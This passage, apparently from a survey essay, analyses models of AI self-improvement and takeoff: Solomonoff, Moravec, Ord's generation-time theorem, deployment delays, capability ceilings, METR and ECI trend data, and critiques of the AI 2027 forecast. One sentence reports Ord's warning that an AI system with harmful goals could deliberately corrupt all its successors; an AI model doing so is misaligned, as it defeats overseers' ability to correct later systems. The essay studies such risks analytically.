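The model's most important omission, which works in the other direction, is the compute needed for experiments. The only compute in the model runs the AI researchers, so they never have to wait for chips to test their ideas. If Whitfill and Wu's second estimate is right, experiments would limit progress even when both of Tadepalli's conditions hold. The omission also affects his measurement of efficiency, because he attributes past gains only to growth in the number of researchers. Using Ho and Whitfill's figure for OpenAI's research inputs,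 which also includes compute, lowers the efficiency ratio from 1.07 to about 0.79.

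## How long each round takes, and what ends the acceleration

In most of the research models, each improvement immediately speeds up further research. In practice, when an AI system discovers a better training method, research speeds up only after a company has trained, tested and deployed a successor using that method. The length of this delay affects whether growth can be singular and how a takeoff would end.

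### Solomonoff's equations

Ord's four-year timetable simplifies Solomonoff's original. Solomonoff (1985) assumed in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* that the cost of computing halves every four years, and every two years once artificial computer scientists match the human community in capacity. Genewein and colleagues credit him with the first discussion of hyperbolic growth in AI self-improvement.

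His model has two equations,

dc/dt = Rx and d(log x)/dt = kc,

where c is the size of the computer science community, human and artificial together, and x is the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. R is yearly spending on AI researchers. If R is 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys the equivalent of the whole human community. The constant k is about 0.17, which makes x double every four years when c is 1.

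Together, the equations give dc/dt = ½k(c² − 1) + R. When c is large, it grows at a speed roughly proportional to c², so it becomes infinite in finite time for any positive R. Solomonoff calculated that this takes 4.6 years if R is 1, 11.1 years if R is 0.1 and 21.5 years if R is 0.01. Spending a hundredth as much makes the singularity take less than five times as long to arrive, because computing keeps getting cheaper in the meantime.

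Solomonoff estimated that machines equal to 10,000 human brains would cost $100 billion in 1985 and $100 million forty years later. Spending $10 million a year from then on makes R equal to 0.1, so the singularity comes about 11 years after the spending starts. He warned that infinities in science usually mean the equations are breaking down, but thought the community would very likely grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years.

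In Solomonoff's equation, c reaches 100 only about six weeks before the singularity. By then the cost of computing halves every two weeks, so engineers would have to design a new generation of chips, manufacture it and put it to work in roughly that time. Solomonoff knew that past progress had relied on radically new technologies, such as the transistor and the integrated circuit, but his equations leave out the time it takes to introduce them.

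### How much speed-up Moravec needed

Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, explored how strong the feedback has to be. He let W stand for the world's knowledge and V for computer speed, and assumed that each addition to knowledge multiplies speed, so V = e^W. If people add to knowledge at a steady rate, computer speed grows exponentially, as it had for decades. If computers do the research, knowledge grows at the rate dW/dt = V, and both W and V become infinite in finite time.

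Moravec considered V = e^W "surely too optimistic", because new discoveries often make old ones obsolete, so he tried weaker links between knowledge (W) and speed (V). Growth is only exponential if V = W, but there is a singularity if V = W². V could equal W² if more knowledge increased both the speed of each computer and the number of computers. He was surprised to find the threshold for a singularity between W and W², where he had expected growth to be tame.

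Hanson's mailing-list post *Re: Hans Moravec* (1999) quotes an objection from Hal Finney, who had presented similar equations himself. Finney doubted that knowledge could keep growing in proportion to total computing power, because returns would diminish and so many computers and people would become harder to coordinate. This is a good reason to doubt the equations, but it does not by itself remove the singularity. If V is e^W, a singularity still occurs even when research speed rises only with the hundredth root of computing power. Removing it would require either much steeper losses or a weaker link between knowledge and computer speed.

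In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (2003) located the threshold more precisely, at products of nested logarithms such as A log A log(log A). Ord's classification places the edge of singular growth at the same products.

Ord translates the result into generations of machines. Suppose the first generation takes two years to design its successor. If the nth generation works n times as fast as the first, the total design time grows without limit. If it works n² times as fast, the total approaches about 3.3 years. For the total to stay finite, speed relative to the first generation therefore has to grow somewhat faster than n.

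### Infinitely many rounds in a finite time

Ord treats the improvement loop as a series of explicit rounds. He calls the length of a full round the generation time, a term from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. When a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker from 30 metres away, the volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, the time the sound takes to reach the microphone. These steps are short enough for a smooth equation to describe the howl well enough, but in AI research a round might take months or years.

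He then proves that growth in rounds has a singularity if and only if two conditions hold:

- The generation times have a finite sum, so infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time.
- The gains in capability have an infinite sum, so capability eventually passes every finite level.

If the generation times have an infinite sum, only finitely many rounds can finish before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount, so capability is still finite on that date. If the gains have a finite sum, capability can never exceed its starting level plus that sum. If instead the generation times have a finite sum, t*, and the gains have an infinite sum, capability passes any given level after finitely many rounds, all of which finish before t*.

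Larger gains per round cannot make up for rounds that don't shorten fast enough. In the next table, capability starts at 10. Each round either squares it or adds 1, and takes either one year or half as long as the round before.

| Rounds completed | Capability, squaring | Capability, adding 1 | Years passed, one-year rounds | Years passed, halving rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
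| 1 | 100 | 11 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 10^4 | 12 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 10^8 | 13 | 3 | 1.75 |
| 5 | 10^32 | 15 | 5 | 1.94 |
| 10 | 10^1,024 | 20 | 10 | 1.998 |

Squaring capability every year doubles its exponent every year. This growth is double-exponential, but capability is still finite at every date. If the first round instead takes a year and each later round takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many rounds fit into two years, so there is a singularity at year 2 even if each round adds only 1 to capability.

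The smooth equation dA/dt = A² has a singularity because it compounds every gain immediately. If A starts at 10 and time is in years, A reaches infinity after a tenth of a year. If a company instead adds A² once a year, A is only 110 at the end of the first year.

Doubling times can hide this difference. In the tenth year of annual squaring, capability doubles about 1,700 times, or roughly once every five hours. The doubling time shrinks towards zero, but there is no singularity because each round still takes a year. Ord therefore recommends tracking generation time, and suggests that policymakers might require AI companies to report it, especially for pre-training and for later training on tasks with automatically checkable answers.

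Two of Ord's examples show how little the theorem depends on the size of the gains. In one, the nth round takes 1/n years and multiplies capability A by 2^A. Starting from 1, capability rises to 2, 8, 2,048 and then a 620-digit number in about two years. There is no singularity, because the total time, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, is infinite. In the other example, the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to capability. The rounds now take about 100.6 years in total, and the gains still add up to infinity, so there is a singularity.

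But one second before that singularity, capability has risen by only about 2,200. The process without a singularity passed that level almost a century earlier. The theorem identifies which processes reach infinity, but a planner who cares about a particular level of capability would also want to know other things, such as when each process reaches that level.

Ord concludes that superexponential growth without a singularity is the default once a model includes rounds. With rounds of fixed length, it occurs whenever the gain per round grows more than proportionally with capability, whereas in smooth equations it occurred only in a narrow range.

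### Equations with a fixed delay

A modeller can also keep a smooth equation and add a delay, so that today's progress depends on earlier capability. Ord notes that if the delay is fixed, growth can be superexponential but can't have a singularity. A singularity is possible if the delay shrinks towards zero quickly enough.

Li and colleagues, who cite Ord's paper, proved a matching result for Jones's research equation. In their version, an improvement takes a time D to deploy. The AI workforce therefore depends on software quality at time t − D, while the difficulty of finding new ideas depends on software quality now. If B stands for A^β, the equation simplifies to

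dB/dt = C × B(t − D)^r,

where C is a constant and r is the returns ratio. During the first period of length D, the right-hand side depends only on values from before the start, so B grows by a finite amount. The same is true of the next period, and the next, so B is finite at every date, whatever the value of r.

If r is above 1, the logarithm of A is eventually multiplied by about r in each period. With GovAI's value of 1.39 for r and a three-month delay, the logarithm doubles about every 6.4 months, so software that had improved a thousandfold would reach a total improvement of a millionfold about 6.4 months later. With a one-month delay, the doubling time falls to about 2.1 months.

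The delay also matters at levels of improvement far short of infinity. Suppose software doesn't change for three months, then starts growing at a rate equivalent to one doubling every 4.5 months. With GovAI's values, the equation without a delay reaches infinity after 16.7 months. With a three-month delay, software has improved only about tenfold by then, and a thousandfold improvement takes about 33 months instead of 15.5.

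If deployment takes only one day, however, progress stays within about 15% of the speed predicted by the equation without a delay until software has improved about two thousandfold. Someone could therefore accept Ord's theorem and still use the smooth models for an explosion of GovAI's size if rounds take days. If rounds take months, the smooth models give dates that are much too early.

Li and colleagues' proof requires the delay to apply to the whole loop. They note that it does not cover a system with an additional, instantaneous source of feedback. They also have not worked out how fast software improves when a delay is added to their random model.

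### Which rounds could get shorter

Ord lists loops that take anywhere from seconds to decades. An AI agent can rewrite its scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and organises its work, in seconds. Designing a better pre-training process takes months. Replacing extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique used to print the finest details on today's chips, could take decades.

The fast loops tend to run out of gains. An agent might improve its scaffold several times, but the model inside stays the same, and Ord thinks it very unlikely that such a loop could continue without limit. If each revision helps half as much as the last, the gains have a finite sum however quickly the revisions come. The slow loops have more room for improvement but are hard to shorten enough. Chip designers can work faster with AI, but building a factory and getting a new manufacturing process working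 still take time.

A takeoff would probably combine several loops. Each new model could allow a burst of quick improvements to its scaffold, followed by a wait for the next model. The pace over several years would then depend mainly on how quickly companies can train new models and build chips, even if most improvements took only minutes.

The need to retrain models is the clearest obstacle for software. Many improvements are useful only in a new model, and training a leading model takes months. Eth and Davidson considered AI systems that shorten this time by making training more efficient. In a separate 2025 paper, Davidson argued that retraining would slow a software intelligence explosion but not necessarily prevent one.

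Suppose that each round consists of one training run, the first run takes three months, and each new model finds ways to double the efficiency of training. A company could keep its runs at three months and put all the extra efficiency into better models. Or it could split the gain, making each run about 29% shorter while still giving the next model 41% more effective training. The runs would then take 3, 2.1, 1.5, 1.1 months and so on. Because this example assumes that the gains never shrink, infinitely many runs fit into about 10.2 months, which makes it a finite-time singularity.

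If every run takes three months, a singularity can't happen, however much each model improves. For one to happen, the company would have to shorten its runs, and it might not want to if a longer run gave it a better product than its competitors'.

Nobody expects a company to make an unlimited series of such improvements. Ord expects training time to reach some minimum, which would end the singular growth early. Many steps in a training run must happen in order, and testing a new model also takes time, especially if people want to check the results.

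### A floor on generation time

Ord thinks a minimum generation time is particularly likely to end the acceleration. Once rounds reach that minimum, growth becomes linear if each round adds the same amount, or exponential if each adds the same proportion, which he considers quite plausible.

Suppose that no run in the training example can take less than a week. The first eight runs take 9.6 months and improve the models 16-fold. After that, each run takes a week and improves them by 41%, so they double every two weeks. At 10.2 months, when improvement would become infinite without the one-week minimum, they have improved only 32-fold. They still reach a millionfold improvement about 17 months after the first run begins.

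If the shortest possible run is two months, the same improvement takes nearly seven years. Both floors remove the singularity, but only the shorter one allows an extremely fast takeoff. The length of the shortest achievable round is therefore more useful to know than whether growth is singular.

Ord sketches a whole intelligence explosion on these lines.

| Stage | Length of a round | Growth in capability |
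|---|---|---|
| People do the research | Roughly constant | Exponential, at human speed |
| AI takes over more of the work | Falling | Superexponential |
| AI does all the work | At its minimum | Exponential, at machine speed |
| Capability nears its ceiling | At its minimum | Slowing to a plateau |

A singular equation might fit very well during the stage when generation times are falling, for example if each round is 10% shorter than the last. A forecaster who extended it beyond that stage would predict a singularity that never comes. The forecaster could get some warning from the growth rate, which rises more and more slowly as rounds approach their minimum length.

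### Ceilings on capability

The machine-speed exponential cannot last forever either. Diminishing returns in Jones's equation slow growth but never stop it, because the same rule applies to every doubling of A. Ord regards this as a by-product of the simple formula. A modeller can produce a plateau by subtracting a second term, as in the earlier example of A² − A³/K.

An intelligence explosion could stop before it reaches the limits of intelligence, although writers sometimes assume it wouldn't and so picture the result as perfectly rational or even omniscient. Even an ideal reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world, and couldn't predict a chaotic system far ahead. Ord also describes several lower ceilings. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, and the best possible neural network may fall far short of the best use of that chip. Energy is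 also limited, because the solar system has only one of the galaxy's roughly 200 billion stars and expanding to others would be slow.

Training data could impose an even lower ceiling. Ord notes that existing data contain little about some subjects, especially knowledge that people can't easily put into words. An AI system could therefore be brilliant in general but poor at particular skills. Genewein and colleagues think a shortage of good data may be fairly easy to overcome, because AI systems can generate more by acting in simulations and in the real world. They also think the current approach to AI could reach its natural limits by the end of the decade.

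These ceilings would stop progress at different levels and for different lengths of time, so knowing that one exists is not enough to predict what AI could do after an explosion. If silicon is the limit, a new kind of chip could restart growth, although developing it might take years. If an explosion ends because the first AI systems lack some ability needed to go further, another company's design might get past that point.

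The time it takes to get near the ceiling would be more useful to a forecaster than the date of a singularity that never arrives. Li and colleagues list finding that time as an open problem for their random model.

### Innovations that restart growth

In *Growth, innovation, scaling, and the pace of life in cities* (2007), Luís Bettencourt, Geoffrey West and three colleagues proposed another way for acceleration to continue. They found that larger cities have higher wages and more patents per person. For example, if a city's output is proportional to its population to the power 1.2, a city twice as large produces about 2.3 times as much.

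If a city's output grows faster than its population, and that output supports further population growth, the population heads for a finite-time singularity. Resources are limited, so the city would stagnate or collapse before reaching it. In this theory, a major innovation can prevent that by changing the conditions and starting a new period of growth. But a larger city has less time before its next singularity, so the innovations have to come at ever shorter intervals.

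In this theory, growth resembles a series of rounds, each ending when an innovation resets growth before it reaches a singularity. If growth scales with population to the power of 1.2, the time to the singularity falls by about 13% whenever the population doubles. If the city doubles in size between innovations and the first interval lasts 50 years, the infinitely many later intervals all fit into about 340 years. The resets therefore lead to another singularity, at the date by which the city would need infinitely many innovations.

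A minimum time between innovations would break this pattern, as it does in Ord's model. Capability in that model still grows exponentially once rounds stop getting shorter, but a city in Bettencourt and West's theory needs the next innovation to avoid stagnation or collapse, so a late one could end its growth. AI research has no obvious counterpart to this collapse, because a company that fails to find a better design can keep using its current one.

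### Dangerous speed without a singularity

Ord stresses that his results do not make self-improving AI safe. If AI made research ten times as fast and had no further effect on its speed, a decade of progress at the human pace would take one year. Progress that was exponential before would still be exponential, so the shape of the curve would not suggest an explosion.

The danger comes from processes that speed up less than AI progress does. If AI progress became ten times faster, the technology would advance during a six-month government review by as much as it would in five years at today's pace. AI safety research and discussion within companies could also fall behind. Larger jumps between one model and the next would also give society less chance to learn from the harm that moderately powerful systems cause.

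A tenfold speed-up would also turn a three-month gap between two companies into two and a half years of progress at the old pace. Ord thinks this would make it more likely that one company ends up far ahead of the rest. He also warns that a single AI system with harmful goals could deliberately corrupt all its successors, a danger that depends more on the loop than on its speed.

Solomonoff had a similar worry about his hundredfold growth. He asked readers to imagine the previous century's advances, from relativity and the automobile to nuclear weapons and the computer, all arriving in one year. He wrote that even with decades to decide how to use nuclear energy, people had not done very well.

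## Looking for a singularity in AI data

The models so far describe a quantity A that nobody can measure directly. An observer has to choose something measurable, such as a test score or the length of a task, and a scale for it. Ord points out that even people who agreed on how to rank every AI system by intelligence could disagree about how far apart the systems are. Whether progress looks linear, exponential or explosive depends partly on the choice of measure and scale.

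In chess, for example, a player's Elo rating is, apart from some constants, the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength. The ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other. Chess programs have gained Elo points at a roughly steady rate, so critics such as Thorstad describe their progress as linear, but their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially.

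### Singularities that depend on the scale

Taking logarithms turns exponential growth into linear growth and can hide superexponential growth. For example, if A grows as e^(t²), its logarithm grows only as t². But taking logarithms cannot remove a singularity, because if A passes every finite level by a certain date, so does its logarithm. Ord calls two measures similar if neither can grow without limit unless the other does too. Similar measures always have the same t*, so an observer can test for a singularity without choosing between chess scales.

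A measure with an upper limit can remove a singularity. Ord's example is the mean time between failures, the average time a system works before it makes an error. Suppose a system makes 10 errors per 1,000 hours of work, and its developers eliminate two of them each year.

| Year | Errors per 1,000 hours | Average hours between errors | Logarithm (base 10) of those hours | Hours without an error |
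|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 2.00 | 99.0% |
| 1 | 8 | 125 | 2.10 | 99.2% |
| 2 | 6 | 167 | 2.22 | 99.4% |
| 3 | 4 | 250 | 2.40 | 99.6% |
| 4 | 2 | 500 | 2.70 | 99.8% |
| 5 | 0 | Infinite | Infinite | 100% |

The average time between errors follows a hyperbola with ε = 1. It grows by 25% in the first year and by 100% in the fourth, and becomes infinite in year 5, but only because the last errors disappear then. If the developers instead halved the error rate every year, the time between errors would grow exponentially and stay finite. The singularity requires errors to reach zero on a definite date, and in many real systems they never do.

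Physicists call an infinity of this kind a coordinate singularity, because it comes from the coordinates they use to measure something. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole has one at the event horizon, the boundary beyond which nothing can return. Physicists took decades to establish that different coordinates remove it. The singularity at the centre of the black hole remains in any coordinates, so physicists call it essential.

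The research models have a related problem. Most of them measure software efficiency, which could have a singularity even if broader ability plateaued. Even unlimited computing power might not make an AI system good at every intellectual task. Ord notes that much recent progress has come from training on tasks with automatically checkable answers, and performance may level off on other tasks.

METR's time horizon resembles the mean time between failures. Ord argues that an infinite horizon would mean only that a system was perfectly reliable at the kinds of computer task in the tests. At the usual 50% success rate, the system would not even need to be perfectly reliable, only to succeed at least half the time on tasks of any length. It might still be poor at learning from experience or having original ideas. A singularity in Ord's round-by-round model also requires the rounds of AI research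 to get shorter, and growth in the horizon would not by itself shorten them, because the horizon measures the length of tasks.

### The time-horizon curve in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes AI overtaking human abilities within a few years. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), written to support the scenario's dates, estimated when an AI company would first have a superhuman coder, a system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply.

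One of Lifland and Jurkovic's two methods extrapolated METR's time horizon. It started in March 2025 from 15 minutes, the length of task at which Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded 80% of the time, and assumed that the first doubling would take about 4.5 months. Lifland put 45% probability on a curve where each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, 45% on steady exponential growth, and 10% on a slowdown. Jurkovic put 40%, 50% and 10% on the same three outcomes.

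If each doubling takes 90% as long as the one before, all the doublings together take ten times as long as the first. The accelerating curve therefore becomes infinite after 45 months, around the end of 2028. Its growth exponent ε is about 0.15. The table compares this curve with steady growth, in work time (2,000 hours per year).

| Time horizon | Months needed, steady doubling | Months needed, each doubling 10% shorter |
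|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 9 | 9 |
| 8 hours | 23 | 18 |
| 1.5 months | 45 | 29 |
| 10 years | 73 | 37 |
| Infinite | Never | 45 |

Jurkovic's central estimate was that a superhuman coder would need a horizon of 1.5 months, while Lifland's was 10 years. The dates for reaching these two horizons are more than two years apart on the steady curve but less than eight months apart on the accelerating curve, because so much of its growth happens near the end. The table leaves out the time needed to make the system cheap and fast enough. It also leaves out a second source of acceleration in the model, where AI speeds up AI research even when the underlying trend is exponential.

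A physicist who writes as titotal criticised the model in June 2025. According to AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, titotal objected that the model gave too much weight to superexponential growth, fitted past data poorly, and had too little conceptual or empirical support to base decisions on. Many other curves would also fit the historical horizons but give very different forecasts.

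The date at which the accelerating curve reaches infinity depends only on the first doubling time and the 10% reduction, not on how capable AI is at the start. A horizon of 15 nanoseconds in March 2025 would become infinite in the same month as one of 15 minutes. The curve could still be accurate over a limited range, but the date comes almost entirely from two assumed numbers, and the original model included no uncertainty in one of them, the 10%.

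AI Futures Project agreed that many curves fit the data and that its reasoning had been underdeveloped. It also confirmed that titotal had found a coding error, which exaggerated how much AI would speed up research before a superhuman coder arrived. In an example from Lifland and Jurkovic, AI should have made progress 1.87 times as fast at the halfway point, but the code used 3.06. Correcting the error delayed the median date by about nine months. The correction and other changes, some prompted by another critic, moved Lifland's median for this method from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

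The reply went further than the original on the shape of the curve, though, and argued that the probability of superexponential growth was above 45%. Its main reason was that an AI system much more capable than people would outperform them at tasks of every length, so its horizon would be infinite. If AI ever reaches that point, it must do so at some finite level of computing power and software, but an exponential curve never becomes infinite at a finite level. The reply also argued that long tasks have more skills in common than short ones do, so going from 1,000 years to 2,000 may require less new ability than going from one minute to two.

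The first argument depends on the definition of success. METR grades an AI system on whether it completes a task, not on whether it outperforms a person. Lifland and Jurkovic concede in a footnote that, on this definition, the horizon might never be infinite if success keeps falling as tasks get longer. People's success also falls with task length, and those who tried METR's tasks had a horizon of only about 90 minutes by the same measure.

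Even with a definition that allows infinite horizons, the argument barely constrains the path towards them. The horizon could double steadily for years and then shoot up at the end, or each doubling could take 3% less time than the last, or 30% less. In a comment on an AI Futures Project post about the later version of the model, a reader with a physics background objected to its claim that "the trend must shoot to infinity in finite time" and called such curves "unphysical". That objection is too strong, because a coordinate singularity breaks no physical law, but for the same reason an infinite time horizon would be much less significant than the curve makes it look.

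The later version, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), put the median date for fully automated coding roughly three to five years later than the April version had. Most of the change came from better modelling of how AI speeds up AI research. The new model kept the superexponential trend among its default assumptions, so the dispute over the curve continued.

### A singularity on a Tuesday

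A half-joking blog post shows how easily a fit can produce a date. For *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday* (2026), Pedersen collected five series:

- scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge;
- the number of tokens (pieces of text) that a dollar buys from an AI model;
- the time between major model releases;
- the share of code written by the AI assistant Copilot;
- the number of research papers on "emergent" AI behaviour in the previous 12 months.

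Pedersen fitted each series with a hyperbola, y = k/(t* − t) + c, where t* is the singularity date and k and c are constants. When all five series had to share a singularity date, the best-fitting date was always the latest one the search allowed. A hyperbola whose singularity is far in the future is almost a straight line over the range of the data, and straight lines fitted most of the series well.

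Pedersen therefore looked for series that were best fitted by a singularity at a particular date. Only the count of papers met this test, and it gave a date on a Tuesday in 2034, specified to the millisecond. Without that series, the best-fitting date moved back to the edge of the search range. Removing any other series changed nothing, nor did correcting three wrong MMLU scores after publication. The Copilot series had only two points, so a hyperbola with two free constants could fit it perfectly whatever the date.

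Pedersen concluded that machines are improving at a constant rate while human excitement about them is accelerating. The claim about excitement is a fair description of the curve, but the claim about machines depends on the scales used. MMLU scores and the share of code cannot exceed 100%, so neither could follow a hyperbola to infinity. Pedersen took the logarithm of tokens per dollar before fitting, so a straight line for that metric means exponential growth.

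The curve in the paper count is not good evidence of a singularity either. The method compares hyperbolas only with straight lines, so it can produce a singularity date from any series that curves upwards. Suppose a field produces 100 papers in one year, 200 in the next and 400 in the third. This growth is exponential, but the formula 1,200/(4 − t) − 200, with t = 0 in the first year, fits all three points exactly. The formula has a singularity two years after the last observation, when the true exponential would reach 1,600 papers.

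Pedersen treats the date as the time by which the trend must break, and does not expect infinitely many papers. As with the 1960 population fit, this reading assumes that the hyperbola is the right curve.

### Time horizons since 2019

METR's figures are the best-known evidence that AI progress is accelerating. Its January 2026 report *Time Horizon 1.1* estimated that the 50% horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024.

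If the measurements are sound, this pattern rules out a single steady exponential since 2019. Doubling times could be shrinking continuously, as on the *AI 2027* curve, or progress could have switched once, around 2024, to a faster exponential, perhaps because companies began training models to carry out long tasks. The three measurements cover overlapping periods, so they are not independent. METR later found that a modelling choice had inflated some recent horizons, and cut them by up to 20%. Other estimates from 2026, including one by the UK's AI Security Institute for the 80% horizon, put the doubling time at about four months, so they do not show it continuing to fall below 89 days.

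Three published values of the horizon show the difficulty. It was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, so it doubled about every 5.6 months at first and about every 3.3 months afterwards. A curve through all three points, with each doubling about 12% shorter than the one before, becomes infinite in autumn 2027. If the 2026 value were 20% lower, that date would move to spring 2028. A single increase in the growth rate in early 2025 would fit the three points equally well without a singularity.

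New measurements would normally separate these possibilities. The accelerating curve predicts a horizon of about 120 hours by September 2026, compared with about 50 hours if the horizon has kept doubling every 3.3 months. But the tasks in METR's tests take people at most 16 hours, and METR considers any measurement above that unreliable. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview had already reached 16 hours by the spring of 2026, so the tests stopped giving precise measurements just as the two curves began to separate.

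Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* argues that horizons are already growing superexponentially for software tasks whose results are easy to check. An AI system that can reliably notice and repair its own mistakes can keep going for as long as a task requires, so beyond some point each doubling of the horizon should be easier than the last. This mechanism is plausible and is the one in the table of errors above. It would produce a coordinate singularity on a class of tasks chosen because they are easy to check. Redwood Research also notes that on many other tasks AI systems have poor judgement and struggle to recognise their mistakes.

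### A steady capability index

By contrast, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has risen steadily since September 2024, by about 14 points a year. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, a pace of about 16 points a year. Epoch AI did find an earlier acceleration, in April 2024, after which the best score rose almost twice as fast as before.

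The ECI can rise steadily while the inputs behind it grow exponentially. At Cunningham and colleagues' rate of about 4.5 points per doubling of training compute, a gain of 14 points a year corresponds to doubling compute about every 3.9 months, counting better software as extra compute. AI Futures Project likewise expects the ECI to rise in a straight line as this "effective compute" grows exponentially, although it thinks that AI research done by AI could make the index accelerate.

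The ECI would still show a strong acceleration. Suppose each gain of 4.5 points since September 2024 had taken 10% less time than the one before, as the doublings do in *AI 2027*. The pace would have risen from 14 points a year to about 37 by September 2026, and the index would have gained about 42 points, compared with 28 at a steady pace. The record is much closer to the steady case, so an acceleration that strong had probably not begun by September 2024. A weaker or more recent one could easily be within the error.

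These results do not contradict METR's. Time horizons can grow superexponentially while the ECI rises steadily if long tasks become easier relative to one another as AI improves. But anyone who takes accelerating horizons as proof that AI research is accelerating would have to explain why the broader index has not accelerated too.

### What AI companies report about their own research

A feedback loop would first appear inside AI companies, and some of them now publish figures on how much research their systems do. According to Li and colleagues, OpenAI reported that by mid-August 2026 its coding agents ran for 3.1 workdays for every workday of its human researchers. The researchers were also running more experiments and delegating harder tasks.

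Li and colleagues call these figures operational indicators, not estimates of research labour or of the returns ratio r. The agents' running time is an input to research. Doubling it may double the useful work, or the agents may be retrying the same failed experiment. OpenAI also acknowledged that more compute accounts for some of the change and that people still direct the work. The ratio also has a coordinate singularity, since it would become infinite if no human researchers were working.

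Anthropic's measure has the opposite problem, because it is a share and cannot pass 100%. The company, which used its own models to make the ratings, reported that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. This rapid growth must eventually slow even if research is speeding up. The measure also tracks who leads the work, not how quickly it advances.

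Evidence of an accelerating loop would have to connect these inputs to results. For example, a company could record how long each successive gain in software efficiency took at a fixed level of compute and human staff. If the intervals kept shrinking, outside causes would be less likely to explain the trend. None of the published figures separate the effects this way.

### How many improvements an observer would need

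Even with perfect records, chance would make acceleration hard to recognise early. Li and colleagues calculate how early an observer could detect it in their random model, where improvements of equal size arrive one at a time. The observer records how long each improvement takes and must decide whether improvements arrive at a constant average rate (r = 1) or the rate rises by a known proportion after each one.

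Write ℓ for the increase in the natural logarithm of the arrival rate after each improvement. If an improvement multiplies software quality by 1 + h, then ℓ = ε log(1 + h). For a probability of error of at most α under either hypothesis, the number of improvements the observer needs is approximately

n = (12z²)^(1/3) × ℓ^(−2/3),

where z is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability α. With a 5% chance of error, z is 1.645 and the first factor is 3.19.

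The power of −2/3 comes from the way evidence builds up. After k improvements, the logarithms of the arrival rates under the two hypotheses differ by kℓ. The information in the next wait is roughly proportional to the square of that difference, k²ℓ², so early waits provide almost none and later ones provide much more. The total over n waits is proportional to n³ℓ², and the observer can decide reliably only once it reaches a fixed level. So n³ must be proportional to 1/ℓ², and n to ℓ^(−2/3).

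With GovAI's value of 0.39 for ε and improvements that each double software quality, ℓ is 0.27 and the formula gives 7.6, or about 8 improvements. These take about 87% of the expected time to the explosion. If each improvement adds only 5%, ℓ is 0.019 and the formula gives about 45 improvements, which take about 57% of that time.

The formula becomes exact only as ℓ approaches zero, so it is less accurate for large improvements. Li and colleagues also computed the exact minimum for four sizes. The 5% row below has no exact value, so its last three columns use the formula.

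| Effect of each improvement | Improvements needed (formula) | Improvements needed (exact) | Share of expected time used | Average months left | Total improvement in software by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 1% | 129 | 130 | 40% | 10.1 | 3.6-fold |
| Adds 5% | 45 | – | 57% | 7.2 | 9-fold |
| Adds 10% | 29 | 30 | 67% | 5.6 | 17-fold |
| Doubles it | 7.6 | 9 | 91% | 1.7 | 512-fold |
| Multiplies it by 10 | 3.4 | 5 | 99% | 0.3 | 100,000-fold |

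The exact number for doublings is 9 instead of 8. Nine doublings take 17.3 months on average, which is GovAI's whole period of acceleration. The observer would therefore be sure of an explosion only once progress was more than ten times as fast as at the start. For improvements of 5%, the exact number is probably only one or two above the formula's 45, since the formula is off by about that much in the rows for 1% and 10%.

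Acceleration is easier to detect when progress comes in small steps. If each step is a 5% improvement, an observer can detect the acceleration after software has improved about ninefold, with seven months left on average. But the observer cannot choose the step size, and recording one breakthrough as many small entries would add no information.

Li and colleagues deliberately made the test easy. The observer knows the initial rate of improvements and exactly how fast it would accelerate, and the acceleration starts with the first recorded improvement. If the initial rate is unknown, their calculations suggest, but do not prove, that the observer needs about 1.6 times as many improvements. That would mean about 12 doublings, with 96% of the expected time gone. If the strength of the acceleration is unknown and could be arbitrarily small, no fixed number of observations can guarantee a low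 error rate. An observer who repeats the test after every improvement also needs a stricter standard, because each test adds another chance of a false alarm.

Real observers see papers, model releases and benchmark scores instead of a clean list of improvements, and some of those results are wrong. They also have few doublings to work with. METR's horizon doubled only about eight times between GPT-4 and the 16-hour limit of its tests, although its progress need not follow the random waits in Li and colleagues' model. But someone inside an AI company could know things that the model leaves out, such as whether a new system has visibly shortened the next research project.

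Passing the test would not establish a singularity either, because waits could shorten in a very similar way under double-exponential growth or in a loop whose rounds are approaching a minimum length.

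## Extinction and lock-in as absorbing states

A forecaster could know exactly how fast AI will improve and still not know whether anyone could undo the result. That depends on where a takeoff ends, and some endings may be permanent. The absorbing states in this section represent real outcomes such as extinction, whereas the absorbing state at infinity is a convention about what a growth process does after it explodes.

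### A chain with two endings

Suppose the world is in a transitional state. Each year it has a probability p of moving to catastrophe and a probability s of moving to lasting safety, both of which are absorbing states. If neither happens, the probabilities are the same the next year.

Let P be the chance of ending in catastrophe. Either catastrophe happens this year, with probability p, or nothing happens, with probability 1 − p − s, and the chance is P again. So P = p + (1 − p − s)P, which gives

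P = p/(p + s).

The transition lasts 1/(p + s) years on average. The numbers in this table are illustrative, not estimates.

| Effect of acceleration | Yearly chance of catastrophe | Yearly chance of reaching safety | Chance of ending in catastrophe | Average years in transition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 4% | 20% | 20 |
| Multiplies only the danger by ten | 10% | 4% | 71% | 7.1 |
| Multiplies both by ten | 10% | 40% | 20% | 2 |
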